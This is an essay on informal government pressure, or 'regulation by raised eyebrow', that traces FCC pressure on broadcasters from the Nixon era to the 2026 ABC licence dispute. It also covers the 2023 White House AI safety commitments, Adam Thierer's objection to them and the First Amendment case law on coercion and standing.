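# Regulation by Raised Eyebrow, from FCC Broadcasting to the White House AI Commitments

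## The 2023 AI commitments and Thierer's objection

"Regulation by raised eyebrow" means steering licensed companies through signs of official displeasure, without issuing a rule or an order. The phrase comes from American broadcasting, where stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to transmit. A station that loses its licence goes off the air, so station owners had good reason to care what the commissioners disliked, even where no rule forbade it. Critics have seen something similar in the voluntary safety pledges that the Biden White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023.

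The raised eyebrow is one form of jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private parties through speech, meetings or threats. A witness from the Hoover Institution (2025) told a Senate committee that to jawbone is to persuade or pressure "by the force of one's position of authority". Soft law, a friendlier term, covers guidance, codes, standards and pledges that shape conduct without being legally binding. In ordinary rulemaking, by contrast, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, issues a final version and must defend it in court if someone with a stake in it sues.

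### What the companies promised

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to a list of commitments. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists their representatives as the chief executives of Anthropic, Inflection AI and Amazon Web Services, and other senior executives from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House named eight more companies that signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

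The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The first concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find what harm it can do. The companies agreed to bring in independent experts and to look at whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or exploit software flaws, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. They also agreed to test for bias and discrimination, and to publish reports on each significant new model that include its limitations and safety test results.

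On security, the companies promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, by limiting staff access and watching for insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who found weaknesses. On information sharing, they would set up or join a forum for common safety standards and for sharing news of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. For audio and images, they would develop a watermark or another record of origin, along with tools for checking whether content came from their systems. The watermark or record had to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user.

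Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the text lists as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. Those promises therefore covered no model that anyone could use on the day of the announcement. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, moved the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, which makes sense for signatories such as Adobe or Salesforce that might never have built a model more powerful than GPT-4.

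Some commitments are also worded more firmly than others. Companies "commit to publish" their reports but only "work toward" sharing information. The eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, hardly constrains an AI company. Neither version sets a penalty for breaking a promise or appoints anyone to check compliance.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House's July document described them as only a first step towards "binding obligations" and said that safe AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the president called the commitments "real" and "concrete", promised further executive action in the weeks ahead and said that the administration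 would work with both parties on legislation. By September the White House was calling the commitments a "bridge to government action" and confirming that it was drafting an executive order, which Biden issued on 30 October.

### What Thierer said

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has written about communications regulation since the 1990s. He used the phrase "raised eyebrow" about the FCC in a 2020 law journal article and again in March 2025 on FIRE's podcast *A tech policy bonanza! The FCC, FTC, AI regulations, and more*, while discussing a letter from the FCC's chairman to Google. On the podcast, he explained the phrase with a story about a chairman who calls in a network and asks, "You're going to run what tonight?", after which the programme disappears from the schedule. His known remarks on the 2023 AI commitments use other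 words, so applying the phrase to them is an extension of what he said.

Thierer made the most direct of those remarks on 30 October 2023, the day of the executive order. In the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he wrote that the administration had so far concentrated on "pressuring major AI innovators to make voluntary concessions" on safety and data sharing. The remark is a single clause in an article about something else, and he did not explain how the pressure worked.

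In an article of 1 January in The Washington Times (2024), Thierer predicted that "so much AI regulation is going to happen off the books", through "jawboning, regulatory intimidation and sometimes just direct threats". He compared the implied threat of regulation to the sword of Damocles, which does its damage without falling. A company that fears the president's displeasure, he said, is "probably going to fall in line with whatever they want". The newspaper added that such pressure had been the dominant form of indirect regulation in other technology sectors, including telecommunications, which is the closest the interview comes to the comparison with broadcasting. It also reported that people in the industry worried Biden's appointees would try to enforce the voluntary agreements privately.

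Two other Thierer quotations about informal pressure mainly concern other government actions. In FedScoop's *Experts warn of 'contradictions' in Biden administration's top AI policy documents*, he accused the administration of using "bully pulpit and jawboning tactics" to get its AI policies followed, but he was speaking "particularly" of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles from October 2022. The second quotation is about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, according to Tech Brew (2023). In a tweet reproduced in the R Street Institute's *FTC investigates OpenAI over inaccurate information from ChatGPT*, Thierer called the agency's letter a "nastygram", meaning a set of probing questions with an unspecified threat behind them, and predicted "a lot of jawboning and regulation-by-intimidation".

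### The argument as four premises

Thierer never laid the objection out step by step. What follows is a reconstruction from his scattered remarks:

1. The government held leverage over the companies: powers it already had that could make refusal expensive.
2. It asked in a way that made refusal costly.
3. The companies promised things that no statute required.
4. Since there was no rule or order, there was no public process and nothing for a court to review.

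If all four hold, the White House used pressure to get what would otherwise have required legislation or rulemaking, and it avoided the legal checks on both.

Thierer's October article offers three candidates for the first premise. The first is the FTC's broad power over unfair and deceptive practices in every market. The second is federal procurement, which he said gives the executive branch "considerable leverage" over how firms develop AI. The third is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that the executive order used to make developers of the riskiest models notify the government and hand over their safety-test results. All three were real powers that existed before July, but Thierer was describing how the government might use them under the October order, three months after the first companies had signed. The FTC's investigation fits the timing best, but it involved only one of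 the seven signatories, and nobody has shown that the White House linked it to the pledges. The order's use of the Defense Production Act was also disputed. Thierer himself told a House subcommittee in 2024 that the order turned a law for encouraging production "on its head".

The second premise is harder to support. Thierer's sword of Damocles is a claim about what executives feared, but he named no company that hesitated and no official who warned one. The White House did publicly announce regulation alongside the pledges. But a threat normally depends on whether its target complies, and Biden said that the order and the legislation were coming anyway, so a company could not have escaped them by signing. It might still have signed in the hope of gentler rules or to avoid annoying a president, and that second motive is close to what Thierer describes. However, the Washington Times article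 notes that Microsoft and Google had themselves called for regulation, and firms that want rules need less pressure to sign. The White House also says that it held a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity in 2023 at the companies' request.

The third premise is the easiest to grant, because the companies made their pledge only until there were regulations on "substantially the same issues", which implies that no such regulations existed yet. It is less clear how much the companies gave up. Thierer wrote in the October article that developers already used red-team tests regularly. If so, the best-known commitment mostly formalized what they were already doing. The watermarking commitment required more, since it referred to mechanisms that the companies still had to develop.

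The White House documents support the part of the fourth premise about public process. They describe consultations with twenty foreign governments and separate meetings with civil rights, labour and consumer groups, but no published draft and no call for comments. The part about courts needs a qualification, because a public promise can have legal effects even if the government never turns it into a rule. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the FTC could treat a broken pledge as deception of consumers. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, who share much of Thierer's hostility to the pledges, reply in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that the agency would then have to go to court in public, before a judge who might well be sceptical. Either way, a court would examine the pledge only after an alleged breach,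 and would not examine the White House's original request. Even the pledge might not reach a court, since Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements.

### Is his line on soft law consistent?

Thierer has himself spent years recommending informal governance. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, the law journal article that uses the phrase "raised eyebrow", argues that technology now moves too fast for statutes and formal rules, and that soft law is often the best available substitute. He recommends it as a second-best even to people who would prefer deregulation. His list of soft-law tools includes informal consultations with government and "voluntary codes of conduct", which fairly describes what the AI companies signed. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023),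 the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the commitments on the same grounds, as soft law that government and industry could write and revise faster than legislation.

So his objection depends on distinguishing good soft law from bad pressure. The usual distinction is that soft law is collaborative and jawboning is not. Technology Liberation Front's *"Soft Law" & Emerging Tech Governance*, a page on a blog that lists many of his writings, includes the word "collaborative" in its definition of soft law, but the 2020 article does not. It lists "agency threats" among the FCC's soft-law techniques, in the same sentence as industry consultations and guidance documents. It then describes the letters in which the FCC questioned broadcasters about their programmes, with an implied threat of losing the licence. Thierer was describing the practice, not praising it, and he called its use controversial.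 Still, by his own definition, the White House could have used a raised eyebrow without stepping outside soft law.

The presence of a threat also can't explain why Thierer likes some cases and not others. He treats the video game industry's rating board, founded in 1994, as a relative success, though by his account the industry created it in response to pressure from federal and state lawmakers who were proposing formal restrictions on sales to children. Hollywood's old Hays Code was also created to appease politicians, but Thierer criticizes it because it tightly limited what filmmakers could do. In both cases he judges the scheme by what it demanded and how well it worked, and doesn't ask whether anyone had pressured the industry to adopt it.

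A more defensible objection concerns procedure. In the closing lessons of the article, Thierer calls open public comment and continuing public input "essential" to soft law, and though he allows some room for private bargaining, he wants most proceedings and all major decisions in the open. The 2023 commitments fall short of that. He also cares whether voluntary guidance stays voluntary. In his October 2023 article, he saw nothing wrong with agencies using the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and in his 2024 testimony he praised the framework as a flexible way to handle risk. He feared that agencies would gradually convert it into "back-door" regulation. The 2023 commitments raise the same concern because their text describes them as a first step to binding obligations, although obligations imposed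 through open legislation would not be back-door regulation.

Read this way, Thierer's position is consistent, but it is a weaker charge than "regulatory intimidation", because a closed process can be bad without intimidating anyone. For the stronger charge, he would need some measure of how much power stood behind the request. The 2020 article contains the beginnings of one in his observation that older agencies with extensive authority do more of the steering and expect companies to treat "voluntary" guidance almost as formal regulation. He had in mind agencies like the FCC, which could end a broadcaster's business by revoking its licence.

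## How the FCC pressed broadcasters without making rules

The FCC's power over broadcasters comes from the terms of their licences. In the 1920s stations drowned out one another's signals, so Congress had the government license each frequency in an area to one party and bar everyone else from using it. Henry Geller, the FCC's general counsel from 1964 to 1970, describes the terms in *First Amendment and Electronic Media*. A station pays nothing for its frequency and volunteers to serve the public interest in return. Its licence lasts a fixed period (three years in Geller's time, eight now), and to renew it the station must satisfy the FCC that it has served the public interest.

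It is hard to say what a broadcaster must do to have its license renewed. In 1973 the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, told an audience of broadcasters that nobody in the room could state the commission's renewal policies: "You couldn't tell me. I couldn't tell you". Geller thinks the commission preferred it that way. The more precisely it defined good programming, the closer it came to violating the First Amendment, and section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 separately forbids the commission to censor.

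In 1974 FCC staff worked out how to use the vague public interest standard to get round the ban on censorship. Ferguson (1976), the court opinion in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, records their reasoning. Since the commission had to decide whether each licence renewal served the public interest, it could announce in advance what it considered outside that interest, and stations would understand the consequences for their licences. One office suggested treating obscenity "in its public interest rather than strict legal context", which would let the commission object to legal programmes.

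In practice, a commissioner gives a speech, or the FCC sends a station a letter asking about a programme. The station's managers drop the programme because doing so usually costs little, while a contested licence renewal would bring legal fees, delay and some chance of losing the business. Since the FCC has issued no order, the broadcaster ordinarily has nothing to challenge in a court of appeals.

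The chance of losing a licence was low. Geller notes the commission's "obvious reluctance" to refuse renewal to existing stations. But it did sometimes refuse, as with the radio station WXUR, so a station could still have reason to drop one evening's programme rather than take a small risk of losing its licence.

Reason (2025), the libertarian magazine, credits Burch, who used the technique himself, with coining "regulation by raised eyebrow". If that is right, the phrase dates from his years as chairman, 1969 to 1974. The Ninth Circuit's *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979) refers to "raised eyebrow" techniques as commonplace among regulators. People who want the FCC to act have also used the phrase. A 2014 press release reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, asked whether the commission would ban the football team name "Redskins"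 from the air "By Raised Eyebrow", and suggested that the process might already have begun.

### News, songs and talk shows under Burch

In November 1969 President Nixon gave a televised speech on Vietnam, and network commentators criticized it. FCC chairman Dean Burch telephoned the networks to ask for transcripts of the commentary. Within days Vice President Spiro Agnew attacked the commentators in a speech and said they enjoyed a monopoly licensed by the government. Neither Burch nor Agnew named a penalty, and no court ruled on the calls or Agnew's speech. In 1973 CBS gave up its "instant analysis" of presidential speeches and then restored it a few months later, though it is hard to establish how far White House pressure explains the decision.

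Other administrations besides Nixon's did this too. Geller cites articles by Fred Friendly, a former CBS executive, showing that administrations of both parties tried to use the fairness doctrine against their critics. The doctrine required stations to cover important public issues and to do so fairly, and the FCC sometimes enforced it by timing each side with a stopwatch.

In March 1971, after complaints about songs that seemed to promote drugs, the FCC issued a public notice, *Licensee Responsibility to Review Records Before Their Broadcast* (1971). It told stations that they had to know the lyrics of the records they played, and that a station that didn't might not be operating in the public interest. Many people read the notice as a ban, though it banned no song. Five weeks later, an FCC bureau gave broadcasters the names of 22 "drug oriented" songs. Some stations dropped every record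 by artists whose views might offend the commission.

The FCC issued a second notice to clear up the confusion. When broadcasters sued, the D.C. Circuit (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the policy, reading it as requiring stations to make a reasonable effort to know what they were playing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Douglas (1973) dissented in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, warning that the commission might move on to comedy the next year and to news the year after. The appeals court may well have read the notices correctly, but its ruling did little to help the musicians whose records station managers had already dropped because they read the notices differently.

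"Topless radio" was the industry's name for daytime call-in shows on which listeners discussed their sex lives. In a 1973 speech to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), Burch called it "a new breed of air pollution" (Levi 2017). On 11 April the commission proposed to fine WGLD-FM, a station outside Chicago, $2,000 for obscene or indecent programming. Stations around the country abandoned the format. WGLD's owner paid, so a citizens' group challenged the fine, and in 1974 the D.C. Circuit upheld it. In this case, at least, the FCC had made a formal decision that someone could challenge. Few stations would have changed their schedules over $2,000 alone, but they also needed the FCC to renew their licences.

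### The family viewing hour

The best evidence of how the pressure worked concerns early-evening television, because a lawsuit made the networks' private memos public. In 1974 congressional committees told the FCC to report by year's end on what it was doing about televised sex and violence that children might see. Richard Wiley, Burch's successor, doubted that the commission could constitutionally write rules on the subject, and he wanted something "more quick and more dramatic".

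Wiley's staff had been drafting formal proposals, and he let them continue into November. Judge Warren Ferguson, who tried the case, concluded that this was partly for its effect on the networks. The trade press, which network executives read, reported on the drafts. On 10 October Wiley told Illinois broadcasters that if they did not regulate themselves, government action "may be required whether you like it or whether I like it". The magazine *Broadcasting* recognized the method because a tough speech in May about children's television had led the industry to tighten its own rules a few months later.

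On 7 November Wiley met the networks' Washington vice presidents. He asked for warnings on unsuitable programmes and suggested not showing them before 9 p.m. Richard Jencks of CBS noted afterwards that if the networks could not agree, Wiley would urge the commission to take unspecified "alternative action".

The network presidents came to Wiley's office on 22 November. NBC and ABC said they already kept the early evening suitable for families. "Are you saying there is no problem?" Wiley asked. Arthur Taylor of CBS said there was one, but he wanted the whole industry to act together. When CBS had once improved its children's programmes, independent stations had picked up the shows it dropped and taken its audience. Wiley replied that the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal form. David Adams of NBC recorded this as one of several "not very veiled threats".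 Wiley did not press the idea when the executives reacted with hostility. A week later Nicholas Johnson, a former commissioner, asked to let representatives of the public observe any further meetings, and Wiley refused.

NBC was already doing most of what Wiley wanted, but it hesitated to promise to continue in case viewers' tastes changed. On 27 November Adams advised his colleagues that a common policy would serve NBC better "than driving the matter to regulatory action". He thought the FCC might not win in the end, but he wanted to avoid the "time and trouble" of finding out.

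CBS then proposed an amendment to the NAB's Television Code, ABC and NBC announced similar policies, and in April 1975 the NAB adopted the family viewing policy, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Writers Guild of America v. American Broadcasting*. The code barred programmes "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" from the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. CBS moved *All in the Family*, its hit comedy about a bigot, to a later slot. The commission told Congress that FCC action was unnecessary.

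The writers', directors' and actors' guilds sued, as did Tandem, the company that produced *All in the Family*. The FCC replied that its only official act was a report recommending no action, and that a chairman's speeches were not decisions of the commission. Judge Ferguson used this defence to keep the case in his trial court. Challenges to FCC orders had to go to the courts of appeals, but by the FCC's own account there was no order to challenge.

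In November 1976 he ruled that the commission could offer broadcasters suggestions but could not threaten them, and that Wiley's threats violated the First Amendment. He found that the FCC had also violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute governing how agencies make rules, by creating a policy in private, without public notice or a hearing. The networks and the NAB had violated the First Amendment too, because they had given up their independent judgement to carry out government policy and had agreed to compromise the judgement of individual stations.

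Ferguson's remedies were modest. He left broadcasters free to keep the family hour if they chose it themselves. He rejected Tandem's request to have *All in the Family* moved back and declined to rule that every FCC programming suggestion was unlawful. The plaintiffs could seek damages from the networks and the NAB, but not from the government, which was immune.

In 1979 the Ninth Circuit vacated the judgment without deciding whether Wiley had coerced anyone. It sent the claims against the government to the FCC under primary jurisdiction, a doctrine that lets the expert agency consider a question first. Ferguson had refused to do this because he thought it unfair for the FCC to settle a factual dispute about its own conduct, and in 1983 the commission cleared itself. Ferguson's ruling has no force as precedent because it was vacated, but the memos still show an experienced executive recommending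 a policy to avoid a fight with the regulator.

### Promises in exchange for merger approval

The FCC has another opportunity to apply pressure when a broadcaster is sold, because the buyer needs the commission's consent to take over the licences. A buyer with financing in place and a contract that may expire is less able to wait than a station whose renewal is years off. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the communications scholar Randolph May as saying that the commission withholds approval until the companies propose conditions it has "telegraphed" in private, then accepts them as voluntary commitments. In practice nobody appeals, because the company has its merger and would have to attack a promise it made itself.

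Some of these promises concern what goes on air. In July 2025, while seeking approval to buy CBS's parent company, Paramount, the film company Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the deal that month. Ordering a network to appoint such an ombudsman would likely have invited a First Amendment lawsuit.

### Jimmy Kimmel and the ABC licences

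In September 2025 ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel offended conservatives with a monologue about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, responded on a podcast. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, in a clip later played on a show by the free-speech group FIRE. He said that either the companies would take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". He also suggested that local stations refuse to run the programme, and mentioned fines and licence revocations. His remarks were much more explicit than anything Wiley had said in public.

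Within hours Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates, said it would stop showing Kimmel, and ABC suspended the programme. Nexstar needed FCC approval at the time to buy TEGNA, a rival station group. It denied consulting the commission about Kimmel. The show returned to ABC within a week. The FCC had issued no order, so the episode ended without a ruling on whether Carr had broken the law.

In the next round, the FCC did issue an order. In April 2026 a Kimmel joke infuriated President Trump, who called for his dismissal. The following day, 28 April, the FCC told the eight stations ABC owns to apply for renewal within thirty days. Applications ordinarily take months to prepare, according to the complaint ABC (2026) later filed, and none of the renewals was due before 2028. The commission had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years, and it had never called in all of a network's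 own stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). ABC filed on time but called the order unlawful, and it sued in August.

The FCC's official case concerns employment discrimination, not jokes. It says that it was investigating whether Disney, ABC's owner, had discriminated through its diversity programmes, and that Disney's answers to two letters of inquiry were inadequate. It also says that its rules allow early renewal when an investigation requires it. It told Representative Yvette Clarke that it had "both the authority and the responsibility" to enforce its employment rules, which bind broadcasters. Government lawyers warned that blocking the review would prevent the commission from using all its tools to check whether stations were meeting their duties.

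Carr also defends his treatment of ABC more broadly by saying that broadcasters have a duty to "operate in the public interest". Geller offers a serious argument for such a duty. He asks readers to imagine a city licensing its main park for three years to the White Citizens Council, a segregationist group, and keeping everyone else's rallies out. He says the courts would surely intervene, and that a broadcast licence does the equivalent with a television channel. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted the scarcity of frequencies as a reason for requiring stations to air other views. But this reasoning is a much weaker justification for getting a comedian taken off the air than for letting more people speak on a station.

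TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) makes the critics' case on narrower grounds. The think tank calls the public-interest standard "hopelessly vague" and says the FCC should bring an ordinary enforcement action if it has evidence of discrimination. This answers the official rationale well, because such an action would let the commission pursue the employment question without putting eight licences at risk.

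The commission also argued that ABC was in the wrong court, telling the trial judge on 3 September that only courts of appeals may review FCC orders (Shridhar, 2026, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*). Meanwhile, Carr stressed that the FCC had made no decision on the renewals. ABC's lawyer told the judge that waiting for a decision meant ABC sitting with its "head on a guillotine".

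On 25 November 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan granted ABC a preliminary injunction that blocks the early review while the case continues. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She found that ABC would probably show that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech, and that the possible loss of a licence was enough to chill the speech of "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" even before any decision on renewal. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called the FCC a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when someone challenges them. The FCC says that the ruling is wrong and that it expects to win in full.

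*Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026) reports that ABC had also asked for an order against "any actions, formal or informal," to coerce it over its programming. AliKhan refused because the network had not specified what threats it expected beyond the licence review. Her injunction therefore does not stop Carr from giving another interview like the one in September 2025.

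## When informal pressure becomes coercion, and who can challenge it

Critics of regulation by raised eyebrow usually complain both that an official coerced someone and that no court will ever review it, but these are separate problems. An official can make a crude threat that never reaches a judge, and a company can sue over a stern letter and lose because the letter contained no threat. Coercion is mainly a question of First Amendment law, while administrative law and the rules about who may sue determine whether a court will hear the case.

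### Bantam Books and Vullo

The Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that could recommend prosecutions for obscenity but could not punish anyone itself. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people. It asked for the distributor's "cooperation", mentioned that the local police had the lists too, and pointed out its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer followed up with visits, and the distributor stopped circulating the books. Four publishers sued. The state said that it had merely advised booksellers of their legal rights, but the Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily. The Court also objected that the publishers got no hearing before the commission listed their books and no judicial review afterwards.

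The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with much more power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate insurers and bring civil charges against them. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members. One policy illegally covered gun owners for intentional crimes. In February 2018, after a gunman murdered 17 people at a Florida school, she met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. By the NRA's account, she raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and said she would be "less interested" in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters urging insurers and banks to weigh the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms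 eventually paid $13.3 million in fines.

All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid claim if its account was true. Vullo could condemn the NRA and punish violations of insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA for its views, even though some of the insurance was illegal.

Lower courts usually weigh four factors in such cases: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. The Court called these "helpful guideposts". The ultimate test is whether a reasonable person who knew the context could take the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Justice Gorsuch warned about relying on the list. The appeals court had used it and still reached the wrong answer, because it judged the letters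 and the Lloyd's meeting separately and so found nothing wrong with either.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a president says in a televised address that local news has become too gory, and asks stations to think of the children watching. He names no station and mentions no penalty. Some managers may worry because a president has so much power, but this is almost certainly persuasion. Officials may criticize speech forcefully and hope that people listen. A court might see it differently if an aide called a station owner the same week about a pending merger, because it would consider the speech and the call together.

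Suppose a licensing commissioner tells a reporter that she found Channel 6's documentary irresponsible and will remember it when the station's licence comes up for renewal. Her tone is mild, but she has direct power over the station, has singled it out and has mentioned the consequence. If the station cancels the sequel and its memos discuss the licence, all the factors except tone point to coercion. Without the remark about renewal, the case is much harder to decide. Vullo conceded that a threat need not be explicit, and the Court said that people feel less free to ignore officials with more direct authority over them. But if criticism from a powerful official were always coercion, no regulator could criticise the industry she regulates.

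Finally, a fire inspector finds minor violations at a cinema and offers to overlook them if the owner cancels a film. This is the easiest of the three cases, even though he is the friendliest of the officials. Under *Vullo*, a promise to overlook violations in return for compliance counts the same as a threat to prosecute a refusal.

Suppose the official asks for extra sprinklers instead of asking the owner to cancel the film. The owner is under just as much pressure and may likewise have no legal duty to comply. But he no longer has a First Amendment claim, because nobody is trying to suppress or punish speech. As Justice Jackson explained in her *Vullo* concurrence, coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and ordinary law enforcement often involves it. A promise to test a product or protect a secret is usually more like installing the sprinklers than canceling the film. A promise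 to publish something is harder to classify, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak.

Someone who objects to the sprinkler deal therefore needs a different legal argument, for example that the official exceeded his statutory powers or skipped a required procedure.

### Who can get into court

Challengers normally bring those arguments against a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets courts review only "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must settle someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. A speech, a telephone call or a letter expressing concern will usually fail this test, even if the recipient loses business as a result.

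A warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accuses a company of breaking the rules and sets a deadline for changing its behaviour. As Jerry Brito recounts in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), the agency has sometimes told government purchasers not to deal with the company until it resolves the matter. Yet when companies sued, the FDA argued that the dispute was not ready for a court.

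Presidents are even harder to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a House seat because of how the government counted overseas federal employees in the census. The Supreme Court held that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final, since the president could still change the figures before sending them to Congress. It also held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. Congress had not mentioned the president, and out of respect for the separation of powers the Court would not assume that it meant to include him. Courts can still consider whether a president has violated the Constitution, usually in a suit against the officials who carry out his orders. But a company that objects only to the lack of public notice and comment has no claim against the president under the Act.

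A company that has agreed is also unlikely to sue, especially if, like the broadcasters seeking merger approval, it got something in return. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes "purportedly voluntary" deals in which the Trump administration's targets gave in to its demands in return for relief from executive action. The company will also have to keep dealing with the same officials. The pressure often concerns somebody else's speech, which the company has little reason to defend at its own expense. After President Biden said in 2021 that social media platforms were "killing people" with misinformation, a Facebook executive wrote to the Surgeon General that he was keen to "de-escalate and work together", according to Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*. Three years later, in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that he regretted not being more outspoken.

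People whose speech a company removed may lack standing to challenge the officials who pressed the company. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that Biden officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, which requires a personal injury that the defendants caused and the court can remedy. The platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content" and had often used their own judgement. Jill Hines had the strongest evidence of the plaintiffs, but Facebook had begun restricting her before most of the government contacts she complained of. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the officials would probably harm them again, and they could not. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

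Under *Murthy*, outsiders must link a particular official's request to a particular removal, which is hard because the requests are mostly private. Álvarez Ugarte classified 92 events from 2021 described in the trial court's decision, and 67 of them were emails, calls or meetings. Most of these are public only because the plaintiffs obtained the records through the lawsuit, and even with those records they lost.

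Some later plaintiffs have done better. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso in Chicago ruled for Kassandra Rosado, who ran a Facebook group for sightings of immigration agents, and for the maker of Eyes Up, an app with a similar purpose. Attorney General Pam Bondi had publicly credited her department with getting the group taken down, which gave Rosado the kind of link between government pressure and the removal that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Alonso told officials to take "no actions, formal or informal" to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group. Judge AliKhan had refused ABC this kind of protection against informal pressure in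 November. Because Rosado's claim was constitutional, she won without any final agency action.

The ruling's reach is not yet clear. In a separate lawsuit over ICEBlock, another app that Apple removed, government lawyers cite *Murthy* and argue that Apple acted on its own incentives, although Bondi had publicly used the word "demand".

The *Murthy* litigation ended in March 2026 with a settlement that bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from coercing platforms into removing content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that the settlement lasts only ten years and covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the two states. Because the parties settled, the Supreme Court's ruling on standing remains the law.

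The NRA won at the Supreme Court but recovered no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 the appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator* explains that the earlier cases involved pressure on publishers and other businesses that carry speech, while underwriting insurance isn't speech. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Officials who do what Vullo allegedly did will now have a harder time claiming that the law was unclear.

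### Wu and Brito on whether threats are good policy

A threat that no court will review might still be good policy. Tim Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends informal threats for industries that are changing quickly, where the facts are "highly unclear and evolving". Wu, a law professor at Columbia, says that without threats an agency must either make a rule on poor information and be stuck with it for years, or do nothing while companies settle their practices without any public input. A threat is quicker to make and easier to withdraw. He thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in a mature industry. American television in 1974 had three dominant networks and a well-understood business model, so Wu's argument gives little support to the family viewing hour.

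Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, replies that agencies aren't limited to Wu's choice between a premature rule and doing nothing. They can also hold workshops, open inquiries, or start a rulemaking and later abandon it, and the law allows expedited rules in emergencies. He is right when the problem is ignorance, because a regulator who doesn't know enough to write a rule should find out more. But an inquiry doesn't stop a harmful practice in the meantime, and an emergency rule has to rest on the same limited facts that worried Wu. Threats therefore still have a use, though a smaller one than Wu suggests.

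Wu also assumes that mistaken threats do less damage than mistaken rules, because a threat isn't binding. He says companies can refuse, and the agency must then take formal action. Brito answers that a threat companies could safely ignore would change nothing, so the threats Wu has in mind must impose real burdens.

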